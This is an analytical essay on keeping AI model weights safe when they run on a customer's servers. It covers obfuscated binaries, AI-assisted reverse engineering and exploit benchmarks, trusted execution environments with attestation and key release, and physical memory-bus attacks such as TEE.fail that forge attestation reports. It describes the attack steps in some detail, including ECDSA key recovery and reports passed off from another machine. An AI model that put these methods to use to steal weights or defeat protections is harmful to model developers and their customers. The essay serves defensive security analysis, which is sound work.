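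But FLOB is far too slow for a commercial language model. With all the floating-point operations disguised, the test models took 10 to 133 times as long to run, and 62 times on average. Disguising only a tenth of the operations still made them about 40 times slower on average. If the 62-fold slowdown carried over to a large language model, a customer who now needs one server would need 62. The slowdown would probably be worse on GPUs, which get their speed from multiplying short numbers in bulk. Hu and colleagues suggest that lower precision could reduce the overhead. They claim only that obfuscation makes a program harder to understand, not that it makes understanding impossible.

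None of these three groups tested a model as large as those AI developers now sell. The largest model they tested, VGG19, has 144 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has about 7,000 times as many. All the tests also used programs for CPUs, whereas a commercial serving stack runs its kernels on GPUs and loads the weights from separate files. The published recovery rates therefore can't be applied directly to commercial systems, where recovery could be easier or harder.

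More parameters don't necessarily make the code harder to recover. Of the six models that Zhong and colleagues used, FastText has the most weights (84 megabytes) but only 11 operators, while ALBERT has about half as many weights but 888 operators. Large language models mostly repeat the same few kinds of layer dozens of times with different weights, so an analyst who understands one layer understands most of the others. But obfuscation's runtime overhead applies to every layer and every answer.

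### What AI has changed

Until recently, a binary protected its code largely because reverse engineering a large program took skilled people a long time. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview can do a good part of this work. They gave the model closed-source programs from which the vendors had stripped the function and variable names, and it wrote plausible source code for them. They then gave it the reconstructed source and the original binary, and asked it to find vulnerabilities and check them against the binary. They repeated this many times for each program.

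The reconstruction doesn't have to be completely right for this to work. A wrong guess about a variable's purpose may waste some time, but the model can go back to the binary and correct it. The vendor's source code, with its comments and names, would save the attacker effort but isn't essential.

Carlini and colleagues say that they found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. Some let an attacker crash servers remotely, some gave full control of a smartphone, and others turned an ordinary user of a desktop computer into its administrator. (How such discoveries affect the race between attackers and defenders is a separate question.)

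This is the developer's account of its own product, and it leaves out most of what an outsider would want to check. Anthropic named no products because the vendors had not yet fixed any of these flaws when it published the account in April 2026. It also gave no failure rate or cost for the closed-source work, and didn't mention whether any of the programs were obfuscated. It did publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of two of the reports, and promised to release the reports once the vendors had fixed the flaws. Anybody can then confirm that Anthropic had written those exact reports by April, but the hashes can't show how often the model failed.

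*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two academic benchmarks that test a related skill, exploiting known flaws. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its choice. Anthropic ran the tests, and the benchmark's creators verified the results. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws, the model succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours each. But all the targets are open source. ExploitBench also supplies the patch that fixes each flaw, and ExploitGym supplies the vulnerable source code. The results make it more plausible that the model can exploit a flaw it has found, but they don't measure how well it reads a stripped binary.

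Some academic work deals specifically with neural network binaries. *NeuroDeX* (2025) uses a language model and observations of the running program to identify operators and rebuild the neural network. It also handles heavily optimised and quantised models, which were difficult for earlier decompilers. It was published several months before Mythos Preview, so it doesn't depend on a model that strong.

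### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that work mainly through friction, by making an attack tedious, from those that impose a hard barrier. They expect friction-based defences to become considerably weaker, because a language model can do tedious work quickly and in many copies at once. A hard barrier blocks a step however patient the attacker is. One of their examples is W^X, a rule under which a program can write to a piece of memory or execute it, but not both, so an attacker who manages to write instructions into memory can't simply run them.

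The line between hard barriers and other defenses isn't always clear. The article's other example of a hard barrier, KASLR, places the core of the operating system at a random location in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to write. The article also describes how Mythos Preview got past KASLR by first using a second flaw to read the location. Without that flaw, working through more of the code would not have been enough. Barriers of this kind also held in some cases. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack.

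A closed binary is friction by this definition, because the file contains everything the analyst needs and extracting it is a matter of work. Obfuscation adds more of this work. None of the three obfuscation studies tested its defence against a language model like Mythos Preview, so we don't know how much of the added difficulty would remain against one. A decryption key that never reaches the attacker is different, because no amount of analysing the software will reveal it.

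The second premise is therefore true only in the weak sense that a stripped and obfuscated binary delays an analyst and costs them money. Against BTD, the general-purpose obfuscators lengthened the work from less than two hours to at most a week, while NeuroShield stopped the tool from recovering many functions. A person might need weeks or months to recover a complete commercial serving stack, though that is a guess. The delay is useful if the thief has little time or the model will soon be obsolete, but less so against a customer who can keep the binary for years and wait for better tools. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

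Licence terms that forbid reverse engineering probably restrain an established company more than the binary itself does. A bank caught breaking them would face a lawsuit and lose access to the vendor's model, and other suppliers might refuse to deal with it. But the bank might not be caught, because the vendor can't see what happens to a copy of its binary on a disconnected computer. The bank's main reason to worry used to be that it would have to involve many specialists, any of whom might talk. An AI model reduces the number needed, although if it runs on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor and block requests to reverse-engineer the binary. None of this deters an employee who acts alone or an intruder with a stolen password, since neither has the bank's reputation to lose.

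## Hardware encryption and attestation

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor controls access to the TEE's memory, rather than the operating system and therefore the host administrator. The vendor encrypts the weights before shipping them, and a key service releases the key only after verifying what software the TEE is running. Knowing the source code doesn't give the administrator the key, so this protection doesn't depend on keeping the code secret.

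### Memory the administrator can't read

Most designs for AI use a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the host program that runs it is called the hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never receives.

Documentation from the cloud company Verda describes the two common versions. Intel's TDX gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key and places a module signed by Intel between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. The hypervisor can schedule and stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory or registers. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor. It also keeps a table that prevents the hypervisor from rearranging pages of memory or restoring old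 ones, which an administrator might otherwise do to make the program misbehave.

The weights are in the GPUs most of the time, so the GPUs need TEEs too. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running such systems, explains that the hardware encrypts all data passing between processor and GPU, with keys that only the two TEEs can use. The cipher, AES-256-GCM, also detects tampering. An instrument on the PCIe connection, like the one in the Hermes attack, would record only encrypted data.

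The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, so the GPU has to block every other way of reading its memory, including those its maker built for debugging. NVIDIA says in an operations guide that firewalls block its developer tools in confidential mode.

NVIDIA has not published specifications for the confidential mode of its Hopper GPUs, so outsiders can only partly check how it works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the mode based on scattered documents and the researchers' own experiments. A developer who uses these GPUs to avoid depending on secret software therefore still depends on hardware whose design is partly secret.

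### One launch, step by step

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture has one version for virtual machines and another for containers (packaged programs that a cluster manager such as Kubernetes distributes among servers). Take the version for virtual machines, and suppose that a developer sells a trillion-parameter model to a bank that runs its own servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives roughly this sequence:

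1. The developer builds and signs a disk image for the virtual machine, and encrypts the weights. It puts the key in a key-management system, with a policy that says which hardware and software may receive it.
2. The bank's administrator configures the host, switches the GPUs to confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the developer's image. The weights may already be on the bank's disks, still encrypted.
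3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, which is a number used only once.
4. A program in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPUs, tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and old reports.
6. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier found, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
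7. The server program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The reports contain measurements, which are hashes of the software that the virtual machine has started. In the usual scheme, each component is hashed before it runs and the result goes into a running value:

$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\Vert\, H(c_k))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $c_k$ is the $k$-th component and $\Vert$ joins two strings end to end. Suppose the sixth component is the server program. If the administrator changes one byte of it, $H(c_6)$ changes, so $m_6$ and every later value change too. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that restores the old value. Real chips spread the measurements over several registers, but the principle is the same.

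Legitimate changes also alter the measurements. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the bootloader, drivers, server program and start-up configuration as part of the measured chain. When any of these is updated, someone has to record and approve the new measurements before the virtual machine can get the production key.

The administrator can't forge a report in software, because the signing key is inside the chip. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. The verifier needs the processor's report as well as the GPU's because, according to Intel, the GPU's TEE relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage data flow between them.

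The weights' key still has to pass through the bank's host to reach the TEE. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on design principles by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a way to do this safely. In its reference design, the TEE creates a temporary key pair, puts the public key in the signed report and keeps the private key inside. The key-management system encrypts the weights' key with the public key. The host passes the encrypted key along but can't decrypt it.

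### What the administrator can still try

Memory encryption, the encrypted connection and the GPU's firewalls directly stop the administrator from copying readable weights out of memory. A debugger attached from the host gets encrypted data. Attestation keeps the key away from any machine without those protections.

For example, the administrator could start the developer's image in an ordinary virtual machine and read its memory freely. But that machine can't produce a valid report, so its memory never contains readable weights. The administrator could also modify the server program to write the weights to disk, but this changes the measurement. Replaying a valid report from last week fails because its nonce is wrong.

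According to NVIDIA, the host can turn the GPU's confidential mode on or off with commands over PCIe. A developer mode also runs the same workflows with the security protections disabled. A verifier that checked only whether the GPU was genuine would therefore send the key even if the GPU's protections were off.

An administrator may also be able to exploit an old version of the image. Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in the server program and ships a corrected image, but nobody removes the old one from the key policy. The administrator can start the old image, which is still approved to receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an enclave is another word for a TEE). The developer therefore has to reliably withdraw approval for flawed images.

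### Who may have what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties. The main ones are:

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Approved users, rules for data and logs | Deciding what data enter and what the service may log | Readable weights, model keys |
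| Platform operator | Host, firmware, network, storage | Availability and a correct launch | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Provider of the confidential-computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools | Correct implementation, patches | Production model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Approved values, key policy | Enforcing and auditing the policy | Host or virtual-machine administration by default |

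The bank in the example is both the data owner and the platform operator. It may also host the key service, which matters more.

NVIDIA claims that the design stops a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory and a thief from taking readable weights off a disk. NVIDIA also claims that the design stops anyone from extracting keys from the virtual machine's usual secret stores or attaching standard debugging tools. The operator can still switch the machine off.

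NVIDIA's list of exclusions is long for a product meant to let a developer hand its weights to a customer:

- vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine
- side channels, such as timing, that reveal information indirectly
- physical attack
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- a malicious image from the model provider
- an application that logs the customer's data

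Of the three attackers, the design mainly defends against a host administrator with no physical tools. Memory encryption doesn't help against a user who exploits a flaw in the server program, because that user gains control of a program inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. NVIDIA also doesn't claim to stop someone who opens the machine. It writes in its documentation for containers that the hosts "should be in physically secure datacenters". But on customer-held hardware, the customer decides who enters the data centre, and the customer's staff may be the people the developer is worried about.

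NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version of the design that uses software from Fortanix, a security company, for attestation and key release. NVIDIA validated it on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which have about 760 gibibytes of memory in total, too little to hold the trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists four checks: the virtual machine boots, attestation succeeds, the key service releases a test key, and the model answers requests. These checks establish that the parts work together, but none of them is an attempt to steal the weights.

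### Where the key is kept

In NVIDIA's sequence, the developer loads the key into a key-management system on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner controls such a system, and only software policies protect the key, that party is technically able to decrypt the weights. This breaks the assurance to the model owner, however good the TEE is.

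NVIDIA says that the model provider should control the key policy while the customer controls the infrastructure, but this division works only if it is enforced. If the key-management software runs on an ordinary server in the bank, the bank's administrator could read the key from memory, as described earlier, without touching the confidential virtual machine. The design allows for a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them. For the container version, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that the key vault needs a hardware-backed product, although most of the other software is open source.

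The developer can also keep the key-management system on its own machines. The bank's server must then connect to the developer at each launch, which a customer with an isolated network may not accept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that it is hard to build such a system securely and to make it check attestation reports correctly. A cloud provider's key service is more convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can edit the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.

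One suggestion for very risky models is to keep the key-management system offline except when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights. Other recommended precautions are logging every use of the key and limiting how many copies of a model share the same one. A thief can copy the encrypted files today and wait years for a leaked key or a weakness in the cipher, although by then the model may be worth little.

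### A standard for releasing keys

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a preview of an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer approves the conditions under which a broker may release the weights' decryption key and can withdraw access later. The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from the broker, and signed evidence ties the challenge, a measurement of the program and a transport key to one launch. The broker then encrypts the weights' key so that only that launch can decrypt it.

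OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. The 91 public tests all pass, but they only check the protocol's logic on synthetic evidence and certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key. A developer who runs the tests still has to test the actual server on which the weights will run.

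The broker can withdraw access by refusing the next request for a key, but it can't recall weights that someone has already copied. Help Net Security also points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an intact chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key through a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

### The cost of shielding the whole model

NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode achieves "up to 98%" of normal performance. It tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on its B300 GPUs with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Tokens per second fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across the 14 combinations of settings it reports, or 3.9% on average. These are NVIDIA's own figures for steady operation, measured with recent changes to the serving software that reduce the overhead.

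If the figures are about right, hardware protection generally slows a model less than NeuroShield does, and far less than FLOB does. This is because attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and the weights then stay in the GPU. Workloads that send the GPU many small tasks slow down more, since each submission adds some overhead.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, relied on earlier research to call the overhead of enclosing a whole model in a TEE prohibitive. They propose putting a few layers in the TEE and leaving the rest readable. NVIDIA's figures undercut the overhead argument for its newer GPUs, but the researchers also argue for partial shielding because customers may want to train the model further on their own data.

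A thief would then try to replace the hidden layers. The attack that the researchers study is distillation: the thief fills the missing layers with random numbers, sends questions to the original and trains the replacement on its answers. They measure the result by

$$R(I) = \frac{\text{average score of the copy when the layers } I \text{ are hidden}}{\text{average score of the original}}$$

A value of 1 means the copy is as good as the original. When the researchers hid only the last layer of Llama2-70B, the copy kept roughly 75% to 99% of the original's score, depending on the subject. Hiding the two bottom layers, which process the input first, worked far better and made the copy about as bad as hiding the whole model did.

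A theorem about an idealised, infinitely deep network supports this. If the hidden layer is early enough and the thief's replacement for it contains random errors, the final output almost surely collapses to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The model can then hardly distinguish one token from another. Replacing a later layer doesn't always have this effect.

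The comparison with a fully hidden model is less reassuring than it sounds because the thief had only about 51,000 examples. That is far too few to train a 70-billion-parameter model from nothing, so the copy was bound to be bad when every layer was hidden. When only two layers are hidden, the thief already has the other 78 and may do much better with more examples. A developer that mainly wants to stop well-funded thieves should probably accept NVIDIA's overhead of a few per cent and shield the whole model. The partial scheme makes more sense if the customer needs to modify the model and the developer can tolerate some risk.

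### Which parts NVIDIA's design encrypts

A vendor can encrypt the program image so that it is readable only inside the TEE. The decompilers described earlier need a readable binary, so they can't work on the encrypted image.

NVIDIA's design always encrypts the weights, but it's less clear whether it also encrypts the program. For virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says that the inference service comes as an "encrypted CVM (confidential virtual machine) image", but the next sentence mentions only a "hardened guest image" and encrypted model artifacts. In the launch sequence, the developer signs the image and encrypts the model, and the broker releases only the model key. NVIDIA also says that the weights can be stored inside the image as encrypted files, which suggests that the design doesn't always encrypt the whole image.

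For containers, encrypting the program is an explicit feature. NVIDIA describes a component that fetches encrypted and signed images and unpacks them in protected memory, which hides their contents from the host. But the corresponding *Architecture Summary* for containers requires only that the image be signed and the model artifacts be encrypted, so the image itself need not be encrypted. Red Hat likewise lists decrypting a model, checking an image's signature and running an encrypted image as separate uses.

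The design encrypts the weights and protects the program against changes, and a vendor can also encrypt the program. NVIDIA promises that the provider keeps exclusive control of its source code. That is true whether or not the program is encrypted, because the provider never ships the source code, but it doesn't mean the customer can't read the binary. Even in an encrypted design, some software has to remain readable, because a program must start and collect the attestation reports before any key arrives.

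Encrypting the program adds little protection against the host administrator. If the TEE works, the administrator can't get the weights even with a full copy of the program, and if it fails, the program is exposed along with the weights. Encryption could help against a user looking for a flaw to exploit through requests, who would have no binary to study. It helps less if the server program is public, as is the case with the open-source vLLM, which NVIDIA names as one of several servers that can run inside the TEE.

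### A customer who wants to read the code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the opposite, that the program image is normally not confidential to anyone. They write that it should be a generic loader that receives the weights and the architecture as encrypted data, decrypts them and runs the model. It must not contain any of the model owner's secrets, because reverse-engineering the image could easily reveal them. A developer that follows this advice can still hide an unusual architecture by encrypting it with the weights.

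The white paper also says that all parties must be able to audit the source code. The bank's prompts may contain customers' financial records, which the program has to decrypt to answer. Attestation only identifies the program that is running, so the bank needs an audit to learn what the program does with those records. Similarly, if somebody else wrote part of the program, the developer wants to check that it can't leak the weights. The white paper suggests that the model owner and the service provider either share the source code with each other or publish it so that the data owner can read it too.

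If one party compiles the program alone, the binary may contain code that isn't in the source, so reading the source isn't enough. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. The bank can then compile the program itself and compare the result with what the developer shipped. Without a reproducible build, an expert can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or the parties can use a program that a third party has already checked.

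NVIDIA says that the parties don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, approved measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules. But it acknowledges that deployments with high security requirements may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, especially where code handles customers' data.

The bank has some protection even without seeing the code, because it controls the network and the validated configuration denies the virtual machine general internet access. A program that secretly collected prompts would have trouble sending them out, though the program still needs a few permitted connections, such as one to the key service. The bank also has to run this unfamiliar program on its own hardware, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that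 an infrastructure owner can't assume a model owner's software is harmless.

A developer that relies on secret code has a conflict with a customer that wants to audit the program, such as a bank, because that customer is also the one best placed to steal the weights. A developer that relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) has a much smaller conflict, because it can show the bank the source code and withhold only the key. It should still expect that someone at the bank may search the code for flaws.

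### What RAND asks for

RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels for model weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. RAND recommends these levels for models with dangerous capabilities. At both levels it strongly recommends confidential computing where available, with three assurances:

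- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- A key that the TEE generates and stores confidentially encrypts the weights.
- Someone has specified the code in the TEE in advance, audited it and signed it.

RAND asks that the code here be audited, presumably by someone other than its programmers, but not that it be kept secret. At SL5 it also recommends that model owners employ experts to look for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, including the confidential-computing hardware and software.

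NVIDIA's reference architecture, as documented, doesn't meet all of this. It signs and measures the code but leaves the audit optional. The model provider encrypts the weights outside the customer's TEE and stores the key in a separate key-management system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's condition as effectively requiring the key-management system to run inside the TEE, which they say is hard to build on some current platforms. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from scope, although RAND's top levels require protection against them and the customer's technicians have physical access to the server.

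## Attacks on the protected hardware

A TEE is hard to get past with software alone, but a technician who can open the machine can also attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment can steal a key used to certify a TEE's attestation reports. Anyone with this key can make an unprotected computer pass for a TEE, and keeping the inference code secret does not prevent this.

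### A device on the memory bus

A server's main memory is on modules that plug into the motherboard, and data travels between the modules and the processor over wires called the memory bus. Someone who taps the bus while a TEE is running records only encrypted data, or ciphertext.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tapped the memory bus of servers with DDR5, a recent type of memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It consists of an interposer, a small circuit board that goes between the memory and the processor, and an outdated logic analyser that records the signals.

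Their device could watch only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so they worked out which addresses the processor stores on which module, then changed the operating system to put the target data on the module they were watching. They also had to keep flushing the processor's cache, because data that stays in the cache never crosses the bus, and to control the TEE's progress closely enough to start recording at the right moment. The attack therefore requires both administrator control of the host and physical access to the server, which one employee may have at a bank that runs its own servers.

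### The same data, the same ciphertext

The researchers didn't break the cipher. They exploited the fact that it is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe the calculation. To store a value $v$ at address $a$, the processor derives a mask $m = T(a)$ from the address and writes

$$c = P(v \oplus m) \oplus m$$

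Here $P$ is the encryption function and $\oplus$ compares two strings of binary digits, giving a 1 wherever they differ. Nothing in the formula changes with time. A made-up example with very short ciphertexts:

| Step | Address | Data | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 7F3A |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | C209 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 7F3A |
| 4 | 240 | 0 | 51E8 |

If the attacker knows what the program wrote at steps 1 and 2, perhaps because it does the same thing every time it starts, the attacker can make a small dictionary for address 100, in which 7F3A means 0 and C209 means 1. When 7F3A appears again at step 3, the attacker knows that the program has written a 0, without decrypting anything. The dictionary is useless at address 240, where the mask is different.

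Encryption that also depends on a counter would avoid this, but the counters take up space and slow down each access. Chuang and colleagues describe the deterministic version used in servers as a step back from Intel's earlier design for PCs. However, the PC design could encrypt only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to 1 terabyte, and AI servers need a lot of memory.

A dictionary works only if there are few possible values. The cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. An attacker on the bus therefore probably can't read the weights this way while the server loads them. Cryptographic keys are an easier target because programs often process them a few bits at a time.

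### Stealing Intel's key

Intel's two TEE technologies are TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and the older SGX, which protects part of a program. Both rely on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel-signed program that runs in its own TEE on each machine. The enclave's private key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports.

To make a signature, the enclave picks a secret, single-use number $k$ and multiplies a publicly known point on a mathematical curve by it. To do this, it prepares a table of multiples of the point, then goes through $k$ a few bits at a time and fetches the entry that those bits select. Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts. Each time the enclave fetched an entry, they matched its ciphertext against the dictionary to learn the corresponding bits of $k$. If the enclave takes four bits at a time, the table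 has 16 entries, and 64 matches are enough to recover a 256-bit $k$.

This is enough to calculate the private key. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel's attestation uses, a signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, and the private key $d$ satisfies

$$d = (s\,k - h)\,r^{-1} \bmod n$$

where $h$ is the hash of the signed message and $n$ is a public constant. The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side once $k$ is known, so a single signature is enough.

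With this key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and forge reports for any software on any processor. The machine they took it from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

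The researchers took the key from Intel's enclave, not from the customer's workload. The attacker never has to look at the vendor's inference program, so the attack would be the same whether that program was open source, closed source or encrypted. Only Intel's secrecy added much work, because the researchers had to reverse-engineer how the processor spreads addresses across the modules. Presumably nobody has to repeat that work for each server of the same generation.

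### A GPU report from another computer

An AI server needs attestation reports from its processor and each of its GPUs. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report. In tests of dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers inside TDX, they could also present an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications that use dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

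The GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The trusted software in the confidential virtual machine is supposed to make sure that this is the GPU it is using, but the attacker has replaced that software and forged the report that would have exposed the change. A fresh nonce probably doesn't help, because the attacker can forward it to the computer with the genuine GPU and have that GPU sign it.

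In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a forger can replace the TEE's temporary public key in the report with their own. The forged report still shows approved hardware running approved software, so a key-management system that relies on the reports alone would encrypt the weights' key for the forger, who could then decrypt the weight files on an ordinary computer. The researchers didn't try this against NVIDIA's reference architecture or any developer's key service, which might make additional checks.

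The stolen key can also come from a server other than the one running the model. A thief could buy a used server of the right generation, extract its key at home, and use it to forge reports. The thief would still need the encrypted weight files and a connection to the key service, but an administrator at the bank has both.

### Reading an application's own secrets

The same device can also read secrets from other programs, so better protection for Intel's enclave wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues tested this on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' data private. All of its validators (the computers that check transactions) share one master key. The researchers read a validator's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key, though they could instead have joined the network with a forged report.

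The researchers also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors. Because earlier attackers had read the ciphertext in software, AMD had added a feature that hides it from the hypervisor, but the feature doesn't hide it from someone tapping the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, an open-source cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. In a serving stack, the private half of the TEE's temporary key would be a similar target.

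Keeping the code secret may help a little here, because the attacker has to know which memory accesses depend on the key. Yuan and colleagues point out that earlier attackers found these accesses by hand from public source code. But a closed serving stack may well use a public library such as OpenSSL for its cryptography, and a vendor that writes its own cryptographic code instead risks introducing worse flaws.

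Two slightly earlier attacks targeted older DDR4 memory with devices that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used the same dictionary method to extract an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes one memory address stand in for another. Intel says this gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

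### Rebuilding a model from repeated ciphertexts

TEE.fail uses keys to get the weights. HyperTheft, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, was designed to recover a working model from the ciphertexts instead, when the model runs on the processor inside a TEE. The attacker watches each memory address while the model handles an input, and records a 1 if two consecutive writes produce the same ciphertext and a 0 if they don't.

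The program has already loaded the weights, so it doesn't write them to memory during this time. The repeated ciphertexts come from intermediate results, which often repeat. For instance, one common activation function turns every negative number into 0. These repetitions reveal something about how the model divides up its inputs, but not enough to calculate each weight.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network that takes the list of 1s and 0s and produces weights for a new model. They trained it on their own models, which did different tasks from the victim's but with the same type of input, such as photographs. Training took 30 rounds of 15 minutes each on one consumer GPU, or 7.5 hours. These are some of their results for ResNet, an image model:

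| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10), 2 classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), 10 classes, one copy | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, 21 copies voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

(The paper's summary gives the range as 77% to 97%, which leaves out the fourth row.) The two-class attacks needed only one recorded run, but a ten-class attack needs at least ten because HyperTheft makes a separate yes-or-no model for each class.

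Hiding the code or the architecture gave little protection. HyperTheft doesn't require the victim model's architecture, and supplying it barely improved the results for two classes. The attack also worked on several versions of PyTorch, a common framework for running models, and on standalone programs compiled with Glow.

I doubt the attack would work on a large language model, though. The copy is a different model that gives similar answers, and using one yes-or-no model per class is impractical when a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. For the larger vision transformers, the researchers recovered only the attention layers and assumed the rest was public. For the other models, they simulated the recordings because the tool they wanted to use didn't yet support AMD's latest firmware. If a GPU does the arithmetic, most intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory, where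 a device on the main memory bus can't read them. Yuan and colleagues suggest making repetitions rarer by adding a little random noise to intermediate results before the program writes them.

Other researchers have attacked models in SGX enclaves without opening the machine. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights through software side channels. *DNN Latency Sequencing* recovers a model's architecture by stepping through the enclave's instructions one at a time. The second attack is more relevant to the argument for secrecy, because an unpublished architecture is one of the few things that can make copied weights hard to use.

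### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

A running server keeps the weights in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), inside the same package as the GPU chip. Sources disagree on whether NVIDIA encrypts this memory. Jain and colleagues write that the confidential mode of both Hopper and the newer Blackwell GPUs restricts which code may read HBM but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every access too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper's H100 but says that Blackwell's B100 introduces HBM encryption. The paper didn't test this, because no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in confidential mode.

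*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs as well as the PCIe link. H100s in confidential mode didn't protect NVLink traffic, and a trillion-parameter model split across eight GPUs would send its intermediate results over those connections. The paper describes weights in GPU memory (HBM) only as "protected", so Blackwell probably doesn't encrypt that memory.

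Unencrypted HBM is still much harder to tap than main memory. It has no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer, so they would have to open the package and probe the connections inside it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call such attacks technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip. Losing a few GPUs wouldn't deter someone who wants a very valuable model, so the protection comes mainly from the technical difficulty.

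Encrypting HBM also wouldn't stop a thief with a forged report, who gets the key to the weights without touching the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

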